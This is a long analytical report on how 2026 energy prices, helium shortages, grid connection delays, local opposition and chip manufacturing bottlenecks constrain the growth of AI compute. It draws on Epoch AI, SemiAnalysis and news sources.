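US gas prices barely reacted. The EIA expects them to average $3.37 in 2026, down slightly from $3.53 in 2025. Energy News Beat's *Two Gas Markets This Winter* explains that American export terminals were already running near full capacity, so foreign buyers could not outbid American ones for more gas. At the start of December, US gas cost about 30 percent less than a year earlier and European gas about three times as much, according to *Erdgaspreis*, a German market report.

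Electricity prices usually rise by less than gas prices because gas is only one of the fuels that power plants burn. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas, while mainland China gets only 3 percent. Long-term contracts also protected some buyers. Japan paid an average of $16.59 for imported LNG in October, far below the East Asian benchmark.

### What happened to chipmakers

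Epoch AI predicted on April 10 that the war would not matter much to AI even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It rated the risk of disruption as low for Asian chip factories and US data centers, medium for data centers in Europe and the rest of Asia, medium to high for those in the Gulf, and high for funding from Gulf states. It warned that a dramatic escalation could change these assessments.

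Others were more worried. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* suggested that energy costs could make AI chips significantly more expensive. In Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*, David Pan of Moody's said that investment in AI infrastructure assumed an intact supply chain, which depended on Qatari helium, Israeli bromine and LNG tankers from the Gulf.

Gas prices eventually rose more than twice as much as Epoch AI had seen in April, but its forecast for chipmakers held up. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 50.9 percent higher than a year earlier, and its net profit rose 68.7 percent to a record, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) puts the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production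 costs, at 66.4 percent, up 6.9 percentage points from a year earlier. The margin slipped from the previous quarter because a larger share of chips was made with TSMC's new 2-nanometer process.

TSMC could cope with higher electricity prices because its profits were large relative to its power bill. If its electricity price had risen as steeply as the East Asian gas benchmark, its power bill would have grown, by a rough calculation, from about 3 percent of 2024 revenue to about 8 percent. That would have cut its operating margin, which was more than 50 percent, by about 5 percentage points.

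These results don't isolate the effect of energy, because demand for AI chips was booming at the same time. TSMC might have earned a little more with cheaper gas, but the results are good evidence that a very large rise in energy prices did not stop chip production from growing. The evidence is weaker for AI data centers, which are disproportionately in the United States, where gas did not become more expensive.

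### The helium shortage

The war also cut off about a third of the world's helium, which Qatar produces as a byproduct of natural gas. Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers and as a gas that does not react with other materials. Neon could replace helium in some of these uses but might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Iranian strikes in March damaged Ras Laffan, the gas complex that produces Qatar's helium, and Qatar said full repairs would take at least three years.

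Taiwan looked especially vulnerable. It bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Epoch AI still expected the makers of AI chips and memory to get enough, because they could outbid other users.

That is mostly what happened. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). US helium exports rose 70 percent after the war began and the spot price tripled, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. In November a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip company shutting a plant.

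Smaller buyers had more trouble. Polar Semiconductor makes chips for cars, servers and the US military, and one of its three suppliers began rationing deliveries. A laboratory at the University of Chicago had to decide which machines to give up after its supplier offered it half of what it had used the year before. Some suppliers are also drawing on underground reserves, so chipmakers could still run short if the strait stays closed long enough.

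### Data centers and investors in the Gulf

In the Gulf, the main danger to data centers was physical attack. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). These were ordinary cloud facilities, not sites for training AI. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that the damaged facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline six months later.

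The UAE then reconsidered its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, which includes the Stargate project. Officials will probably spread most of it across the country and are considering underground buildings and air defenses. As of September, the first 200 megawatts were still due to open in 2026, but OpenAI, the intended first tenant, had not signed a lease. Other companies pressed ahead, including Microsoft, which is building a 200-megawatt data center in Abu Dhabi.

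This fits Epoch AI's forecast of a medium to high risk in the Gulf. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared the data centers there to ships in the strait: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." The effect on the world's total compute is probably much smaller, since Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of AI data centers, and companies can put their chips elsewhere.

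Epoch AI thought that lost investment might do more harm than lost data centers. Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, but total capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. The war hurt Qatar most, and the International Monetary Fund expects the country's economy to shrink by 8.6 percent in 2026, according to Semafor's *Qatar eyes return of gas exports*.

Oil exporters recovered faster. Middle Eastern crude exports reached 16.3 million barrels a day in September, compared with 19.5 million in February, and higher oil prices made up for at least some of the lost volume. American technology companies were still seeking Gulf money in September. So the high risk Epoch AI saw for this funding has not yet led to an obvious shortage, although a slow reduction would be hard to see from outside.

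### Projects with thin margins

The price of electricity matters most before a company builds a data center. At that point, the company has to expect enough revenue to cover both the chips and the electricity, so a higher power price can make the project unprofitable. Once it has paid for the chips, it is better off running them as long as they earn more than they cost to operate.

The companies most at risk from higher electricity prices are some of the "neoclouds", smaller and newer firms that rent out AI chips and often have less secure finances than the hyperscalers. Suppose a neocloud earns $15,000 a year from each H100 and keeps 10 percent, or $1,500, as profit. If its electricity bill for each chip doubles from $1,000 to $2,000, it loses two-thirds of that profit. On the same revenue, a company that kept half its income, as TSMC does, would lose only 13 percent of its profit.

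Epoch AI estimated that an energy crisis could end some projects by raising their total costs by 10 to 20 percent. Electricity makes up about 7 percent of costs, so its price would have to rise to 2.5 to 4 times its old level to raise total costs that much. Gas prices in Europe and East Asia rose to about the low end of that range, but electricity prices probably rose less. The increases therefore threatened planned data centers in those regions, but probably only the weakest projects.

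Several things would reduce the effect on total compute. Nvidia has room to cut its prices if customers drop out, and companies that rent out chips can charge more when demand is high. A project canceled in Europe or Asia may also be built in the United States instead, which would move the compute without reducing it by much.

### Do data centers go where power is cheapest?

The price of electricity matters only a little. Aaron Bartnick, a former White House technology official, listed cheap energy among the attractions that Gulf states offered US companies. But Epoch AI cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. The UAE's hot climate and small local workforce are also drawbacks. It did offer plentiful land, easy permits and rich investors, and Epoch AI suspects that some companies planned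 data centers there partly to build ties with those investors.

The United States has both cheap gas and a large share of the world's AI data centers, but we can't tell from this how much price affects where data centers are built, because the country also has most of the leading AI developers and the largest cloud companies. The price gap grew in 2026, and by mid-November European gas cost about nine times as much as American gas, but the United States was already far ahead before the war.

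The cost of a large site suggests why companies are willing to pay more for power. Each extra cent per kWh adds $88 million a year to the cost of running a one-gigawatt data center at full power. Building the site and filling it with servers costs at least $50 billion, or $10 billion a year spread over five years. An extra 5 cents per kWh would add $438 million a year, about 4 percent of that yearly cost. An owner might accept this to be close to customers or get connected sooner.

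The price still matters when two sites are otherwise alike, because a company can save $438 million a year by choosing the cheaper one. Electricity prices may therefore help predict where a company builds within a region, even though they are little help in predicting how much it builds.

### How price could become more important

Electricity's share of the cost will rise if chips become cheaper faster than they become more energy-efficient. If every other cost of the Grok 4 run fell by half, electricity's share at 7 cents per kWh would rise from 4 to 8 percent. If the other costs fell by three-quarters, it would rise to 16 percent. More competition for Nvidia could bring chip prices down, since most of what it charges for a chip is profit.

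In 2026, however, hardware costs were rising. In a note that Axios reported in April, two BlackRock portfolio managers found that demand had raised the prices of components used in the AI buildout 17-fold in a year. As long as hardware is this scarce, electricity will probably remain a small part of the total cost.

The price of electricity matters more for old chips. When newer chips push down the rent an H100 earns, it still uses as much electricity. If its rental income fell from $15,000 to $4,000 a year, a $1,000 electricity bill would take a quarter of that income, and if the price of electricity doubled, the bill would take half. Expensive electricity could lead owners to retire old chips sooner, which would reduce the compute available for running models.

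Energy prices also affect AI through the wider economy. The Information warned in March that higher oil prices could raise inflation and interest rates, making the industry's debts more expensive. For a $50 billion data center financed entirely by borrowing, one extra percentage point of interest would cost $500 million a year, compared with $613 million if the price of electricity doubled from 7 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. Real projects borrow only part of the money, so their added interest would be smaller. Investors were also still willing to lend early in the war, when Amazon sold about $50 billion of bonds in a week.

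Electricity prices would most plausibly slow AI through their effect on household bills. Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centers, according to Ostrovsky. Some observers instead blame the regional grid operator's flawed demand forecasts. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

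New demand can even lower bills, because utilities can spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity use grew more tended to have lower average retail prices. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the national average in states with the highest concentrations of data centers, such as Virginia and Iowa.

Voters may still blame data centers for rising electricity bills. The Information reported in March that local opposition was already making construction harder in much of the United States, and that higher fuel prices could strengthen it. Days after the war began, President Trump had the heads of seven large AI developers pledge to keep household electricity rates low. Rising bills could therefore delay new data centers even if their owners can easily afford the electricity.

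## Can a shortage of power slow AI even when its price does not?

A company that can easily afford electricity may still wait years for it, and it can't run its chips until the power arrives. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, puts Anthropic's revenue at tens of billions of dollars a year for each gigawatt. Even at $10 billion a year per gigawatt, opening a one-gigawatt site six months early would bring in $5 billion in extra revenue. That would cover an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $438 million a year, for 11 years. Revenue also has to pay for chips and staff, but it exceeds the added electricity cost by enough to explain why developers care more about when they get power than about its price.

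### From an empty site to a working one

A developer that has found land asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection. The operator simulates how power would flow at the hour of highest demand with the new site attached, to find lines and other equipment that would overload. It estimates the cost of upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. The operator then works out how to connect the site physically and gives a second quote. If the developer accepts, the two sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts building. New power plants go through much the same steps in a separate queue.

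The median US power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). For connection agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months, which suggests that studies and negotiations took longer than construction. These delays also affect data centers, because a new data center has to wait for new plants where the grid has no generation to spare.

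Most grid operators handle connection requests in the order they arrive and charge little for them, so developers file speculative requests or ask to connect the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests they have made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of later requests, because those studies assumed that the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. In an extreme case, a restudy raised one wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running.

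The length of the queue is therefore a poor guide to real demand. By April 2026, large users had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts in Texas, nearly five times the state's record demand. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classifies 311 gigawatts of those requests as "phantom" projects.

Once the paperwork is done, equipment causes further delay. Buyers now wait three to four years for gas turbines and for the transformers that connect generators to the grid, up from about 18 months. As a result, a gas plant takes at least four years to develop, rather than roughly two. A utility may promise a data center 500 megawatts in 2027 and then postpone delivery to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and circuit breakers, some of which are imported.

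A data center can be built much faster. At Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, builders began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was running by late September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The site had a head start because a substation from 2022, expanded in 2024, could supply the first two buildings.

| Step | Time | Source |
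|---|---|---|
| First building at Abilene, from land clearing | 16 months | Epoch AI |
| Power plant's interconnection agreement, 2023 | 34 months (median) | Works in Progress |
| Power plant's full wait for connection, 2023 | 55 months (median) | Works in Progress |
| Gas turbine or generator transformer | 3 to 4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| New gas plant | At least 4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
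| Grid connection in several US cities | 7 to 10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

Some of these periods overlap, so they don't add up to a total.

### The case that power is the limit

Effective capacity in the US, the output that planners can rely on when demand peaks, has not grown since 2010, although power plants' combined full output had risen by 172 gigawatts to 1,318 gigawatts by 2025. On PJM, the largest US grid, planners credit a coal plant with 84 percent of its full output and a solar farm with 13 percent, so replacing 1 gigawatt of coal takes about 6.5 gigawatts of solar. CSIS concluded in 2025 that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region.

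Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reached a similar result in June 2026 from a model of 40,000 generators. They define a grid's headroom as

headroom = effective capacity − peak demand − required reserves

and expect the US total to turn negative by 2027. They forecast 21 gigawatts of new US data centers in 2026, while the grid gains barely 15 gigawatts of effective capacity a year, some of which has to go to factories and other users. In its auction for 2027–28, PJM secured reserves of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent, leaving it about 6.5 gigawatts short. Negative headroom does not mean that the lights go out. It means that a utility can't accept another large customer without cutting into the reserves it keeps for heat waves and plant failures.

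Demand for power has also grown fast. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2026* tracks 93 large AI sites whose capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 gigawatts in two years. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. But the IEA's figure could also be evidence against a shortage, since companies found about 15 gigawatts of power in those two years.

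Morgan Stanley projects that in 2028 the United States will lack about a third of the power that chip sales would require. How much that would slow AI depends on whether supply keeps growing. If the power that chips need doubles every ten months, a supply that is a third short would meet the demand of about six months earlier, so AI would be delayed by about that long. If supply stopped growing, the delay would lengthen every month. The projection is based on chip sales, and companies may order fewer chips if they expect to wait for power.

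Chips that companies have bought and not yet switched on look like direct evidence of a power shortage, and CSIS used them that way. But any fast buildout leaves some chips idle. Oracle began delivering Nvidia's chips to Abilene about three months before the first building was fully running. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as it recently has, and every chip takes three months to install, the idle share is

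1 − 2.6^(−3/12) ≈ 0.21

About a fifth of the world's computing capacity would then be waiting to start even if power were unlimited. Idle chips are evidence of a power shortage only if they make up well over a fifth of capacity, or if they sit in warehouses for much longer than three months.

Executives' statements are useful but not neutral. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Meta knows its construction plans better than any outsider, but it also benefits when governments approve power projects faster.

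### The case that companies can get around it

In the December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so developers can pay much more for it than other customers can. This opens up options such as on-site gas generators and solar panels with batteries. Ho and colleagues added that brief cuts in demand could free 76 gigawatts on the existing grid.

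On-site gas power has the longest track record. xAI's gas generators in Memphis could supply 422 megawatts, while the grid connection could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts when the site opened in 2024. By April 2026, at least three of the seven US Stargate sites planned to use their own gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

Data center companies have found ways to get power even though large gas turbines are still scarce. In 2025 CSIS warned that a gas plant whose owner ordered equipment then would probably not run until 2030 or later. Companies have turned to fuel cells, piston engines and newer suppliers, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that this was far easier than many had feared. Developers have also lowered their standards for reliability. Many of Meta's own AI data centers have no backup generators and aim to run 99 percent of the time, rather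 than the traditional 99.999 percent. Accepting about 88 hours of downtime a year instead of 5 minutes removes much of the extra cost of leaving the grid.

SemiAnalysis projects more than 40 gigawatts of on-site power at US data centers by 2028. Tim Hade, an executive at Voltus, thinks that timeline is a fantasy, according to Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*. He expects flexible demand, supported by batteries, to matter more over the next three to five years. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since SemiAnalysis sells its energy forecasts to investors and Voltus earns money by managing flexible demand. They disagree about which workaround developers will use more, but neither expects developers to just wait for the grid.

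Developers who generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection can also face other delays, as happened at Stargate's planned 2.2-gigawatt site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The developers applied to build two gas plants, saying each would emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that trigger stricter rules. State regulators calculated that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other 388. In March 2026 they postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing more than 7,000 comments. Oracle then replaced the turbines in its plans with fuel cells, which pollute far less but still need gas. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, although Oracle was still telling investors in June that it would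 deliver the site in the first half of 2027.

Solar power with batteries needs neither gas turbines nor pipelines. If its panels average a quarter of their rated output, a one-gigawatt data center needs 4 gigawatts of panels and, for a 14-hour night, 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries. It needs more of both for cloudy weeks, unless it has a backup gas generator. An analysis in North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* found that such hybrid systems could be built faster than conventional supply and compete with it on cost. Google has bought Intersect, which builds solar farms and storage alongside data centers in Texas, according to Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*. None of the seven Stargate sites is planned to run on solar and batteries alone. The closest, in Wisconsin, is expected to get 70 percent of its power from solar,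 wind and batteries. Epoch AI's argument about solar so far has much less evidence behind it than its argument about gas.

### Brief cuts in demand

Grid companies build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of their equipment stands idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data center that switched off during the year's 22 peak hours would lose 0.25 percent of its running time. The grid could serve it for the rest of the year without new plants or lines, and it could keep running through the peak hours on batteries or its own generators.

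US grids could take on roughly 100 gigawatts of new demand this way, according to a Duke University study cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI puts the figure at 76 gigawatts, which is still two and a half times the 30 gigawatts it estimates would power every AI chip sold worldwide through 2025.

Using this potential requires rules that reward flexibility. Grid operators normally assume that a new data center will draw its full load when the grid is most strained, and charge for the upgrades needed to supply it. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, power producers can already earn money by cutting output when there is too much electricity, but large users have no similar incentive to cut demand when there is too little.

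Texas has begun to change this with rules that took effect in July 2026. They let a flexible data center connect at full size if the grid operator may reduce its power use when lines are overloaded, for example from 150 megawatts to 100. Under another arrangement, a 1,000-megawatt data center with its own generators might agree never to take more than 100 megawatts from the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free up tens of gigawatts, but they doubt it will spread quickly because of commercial and regulatory obstacles. The 76 gigawatts are therefore the amount the grid could physically handle, and data centers have so far taken up little of it.

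### How fast the sites grew

In the spring of 2026, news outlets reported that developers would delay or cancel half of the year's new US data center capacity. The figure came from Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 gigawatts to open in 2026 but found only 5 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that. Over six months, their forecast for North American capacity changed by about 1 percent for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5 percent for sites that others build and lease out. They argue that most of the missing projects existed only as announcements. Their forecast is a better guide than a count of press releases because it draws on satellite images and local filings, but its stability does not guarantee that the data centers will be finished.

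Abilene provides a more direct test. Epoch AI estimates the power available to its computing equipment as follows.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW |

The last row is extrapolated from how quickly earlier buildings were finished, while Oracle confirmed the 618 megawatts. The finished site draws about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. In April, Epoch AI had expected it to reach that level in the fourth quarter, so the site finished roughly on time. Abilene combines grid power with on-site gas, which is consistent with the December argument.

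Two other sites are larger still. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November and xAI's Colossus 2 at 946. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Its computing capacity has grown even faster, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Over a year, those rates give

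power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3

compute: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

Compute per watt therefore improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which matches Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. Better chips let developers get more compute without new power plants. A developer that replaced three-year-old chips with new ones could get almost three times as much compute from the same power supply.

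Companies still have far less capacity in operation than they have announced. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts of US capacity, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI is framing compute as the central infrastructure problem*. In April, Abilene was the only Stargate site in operation, at about 0.3 gigawatts. OpenAI also dropped a 900-megawatt expansion at Abilene, which Microsoft took over. Anyone counting OpenAI's cancellations would record that as a loss, although the total supply of compute may not have changed.

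Some delays have causes other than a shortage of power. In 2025, the cloud company Nebius expected to build the first 50 megawatts of its New Jersey site within four months, but construction took ten or eleven. Although the building's shell went up quickly, suppliers delivered late and crews needed months to install chillers and other equipment.

Rapid growth shows that a lack of power has not stopped the buildout, but sites might have grown even faster with a better grid. The evidence from 2026 suggests that shortages make developers pay more, choose different locations and sometimes lose a year or two on a particular site, while the buildout as a whole keeps growing. That could change once the remaining headroom is gone, which SemiAnalysis expects in 2027.

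### Splitting a training run across sites

A frontier training run might eventually need more power than any single place can supply. Developers can respond by spreading the run over several data centers that draw on different grids. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. To split this work, a developer puts a copy of the model at each site, gives every copy different data, and combines the adjustments before the next step.

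The difficulty is moving the adjustments. Suppose a model has 10 trillion parameters and each adjustment takes 2 bytes. A full set is 20 terabytes, or 160 terabits, which a link carrying 20 terabits per second would transfer in 8 seconds. Distance adds much less delay, since light crosses 3,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about 15 milliseconds. Developers can reduce the delay by buying more fiber, compressing the adjustments or combining them less often, though the last two may make training less efficient.

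Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how developers could split a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Finding about a gigawatt of power at each of a dozen sites is much easier than finding 10 gigawatts at one. Epoch AI still expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first, presumably because a single site is simpler to run. The method is already in use on a smaller scale. Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers, and Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to link its own, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

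Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the total power it needs, so it helps with local shortages but not a national one. It also matters only for the very largest runs. Developers can already spread experiments, which use most research compute, over many sites, and they can divide the work of responding to users just as easily.

Single sites do not yet obviously limit even large training runs. Abilene now has the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s, so it could in principle repeat in ten days Grok 4's training run, which used 246 million H100-hours. Newer runs are probably bigger, but a nine-month run at Abilene could use about 27 times as much compute as Grok 4's.

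The limit could begin to matter around 2027. Compute at the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year, and training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these trends let training compute grow about 4.6-fold a year, close to the historical rate of fivefold. Once runs reach their maximum practical length, a developer that trains at one site can increase its training compute only 3.3-fold a year. Developers could keep up the faster rate by training across several sites, if they can find enough power for all of them combined.

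### Local opposition and permits

On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the local ballot measures about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Earlier restrictions had little effect on the national total. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to temporarily ban new data centers. Maine came closest to a statewide ban before its governor vetoed the bill, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. At least four Indiana counties enacted temporary bans, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found no projects there past an early stage. Some developers have sued, claiming that such bans are unconstitutional, according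 to a Heatmap headline that the newsletter Faster, Please! listed in August.

Large companies usually hold land in several places. When a county looks likely to refuse, they often withdraw before the vote, so that opponents elsewhere cannot point to a formal rejection, and then apply in a friendlier county. Local opposition is therefore a good predictor of where data centers will be built, but not of how many. Moving elsewhere works only while enough friendly places remain, and the November results suggest that their number is shrinking. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so the November votes will probably have little effect on capacity before 2028.

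A July 2025 order from President Trump, discussed in the newsletter *The Real AI Bottleneck*, is meant to speed up federal permits for data centers and the power projects that serve them. But the order can't override a county's zoning rules or a state's control of its own land, and the pipeline in New Mexico met both state and federal objections.

Federal regulators also control many of the rules for joining the grid. In June 2026 they approved a fast track for selected power plants on PJM, with studies that take about ten months. Faster studies would remove only part of the delay. About 57 gigawatts of PJM projects have already completed their studies, and since 2020 developers have abandoned 24 gigawatts of projects after signing interconnection agreements. Many could not get permits, equipment or financing. Works in Progress proposes that operators auction places in a fast queue, so that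 the most valuable and realistic projects go first.

### Is domestic policy a better predictor than trade policy?

Rules within the United States affect how long new power plants take to connect to the grid. Texas lets plants connect before grid upgrades are complete if they switch off when lines are full, and projects move through its queue faster than through any other in the country. Other grids offer a similar option, but plants that take it give up payments for being available at peak times. Developers of 87 percent of the capacity in US queues choose to wait for the upgrades instead.

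In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, moderate tariffs on servers cost about as much as a three-month delay. Domestic rules therefore cost a site more than those tariffs if they delay it by more than three months, and they may delay the New Mexico site by well over a year. But tariffs raise costs at every site that imports servers, while permit disputes affect only some. If one site in ten loses two years, the average delay is 2.4 months, which costs slightly less than the tariffs. If one in five does, the average is almost five months, and domestic policy matters more than the tariffs.

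SemiAnalysis's nearly unchanged forecast for 2026 suggests that serious delays were still uncommon among projects due that year. For sites due in 2028 and later, the loss of headroom, the equipment backlog and the November votes make longer delays more likely. Domestic policy therefore probably predicts how much capacity the United States will add late in the decade better than tariffs do, but the evidence for 2026 does not clearly show that it is the better predictor.

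China, which is subject to export controls on chips, has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, so a shorter wait to connect data centers to the grid would give it little extra compute.

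## What limits the supply of AI chips?

Companies outside China can buy the best AI chips, but not as many as they want. Making a chip takes a chain of specialized factories, and only one to three companies can do each of the hardest steps. New factories take years to build, so the supply of chips in 2026 depends largely on what manufacturers decided to build in 2023 and 2024.

### How companies make an AI chip

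The first step is design. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. AMD is the other large American designer. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon gets help with its Trainium chips from companies such as Marvell and Alchip, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's chip data.

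A company that finishes a chip design late can lose its place in the manufacturing queue. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave an example in *Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview from March 2026. Nvidia placed firm orders for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers (a generation of manufacturing technology) well before Google and Amazon, which also had some chips running late. When Google then asked for more, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026.

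TSMC makes the logic dies, the parts that do the calculations, by printing circuits on silicon wafers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which ASML's machines produce. A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on its October earnings call. They include an extra 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, due to start production in the first half of 2028, and a second fab in Arizona, due in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC also expects to more than double its output of 2-nanometer wafers in 2027, according to *整理包* (聯合新聞網, 2026), a summary of the same call.

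ASML is struggling to keep up with demand for its EUV machines. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps another 30 percent in 2028, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, now says these increases will not fully meet demand in either year. Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

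AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it by stacking DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. A new memory fab takes about two years to build.

TSMC then joins the logic dies to the memory in a process called CoWoS, which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and does this advanced packaging about eight weeks before. In October TSMC promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet strong demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Intel offers a rival method called EMIB.

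Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the chips into servers. In 2025 the research firm Futurum Group listed slow growth in assembly among the reasons for the shortage of compute. Installation causes further delay. Patel says technicians have to remove around 15 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after installing them, sometimes only to plug them back in, and that some cloud companies need six months to get new chips running.

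| Step | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | Supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | No factory needed | Not the main limit |
| Advanced wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | 2 to 3 years | Tight, with new fabs due from 2027 |
| EUV machines | ASML | 30% more planned for 2027 | Demand exceeds planned supply for 2027 and 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 2 years | Sold out |
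| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | TSMC nearly doubled capacity in 2025 | Strong demand, but less scarce than memory |
| Server assembly | Many contract manufacturers | Probably months | Little sign of a general shortage |

### How fast chip sales are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI's older sales data show that Nvidia and Google shipped chips worth about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 a year later, though the first figure omits some TPUs. Most of the increase came from the new H100 and its close relative, the H200, whose shipments rose from 32,000 to 422,000.

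Growth has therefore slowed sharply since 2023, but that year was unusual because sales started from a low base and Nvidia had just introduced a much better chip. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth has kept slowing since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had brought in no revenue by the end of July 2026.

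The total stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026). The stock grew faster than quarterly sales because the 2023 surge had made sales very high relative to the small number of chips already installed. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow to the same rate.

Sales of computing power can rise because companies ship more chips or because each chip is better. Google's TPUs show how to separate the two. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent to roughly 800,000 chips, and their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Compute is the number of chips multiplied by the compute per chip, so

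2.0 ≈ 1.65 × 1.21

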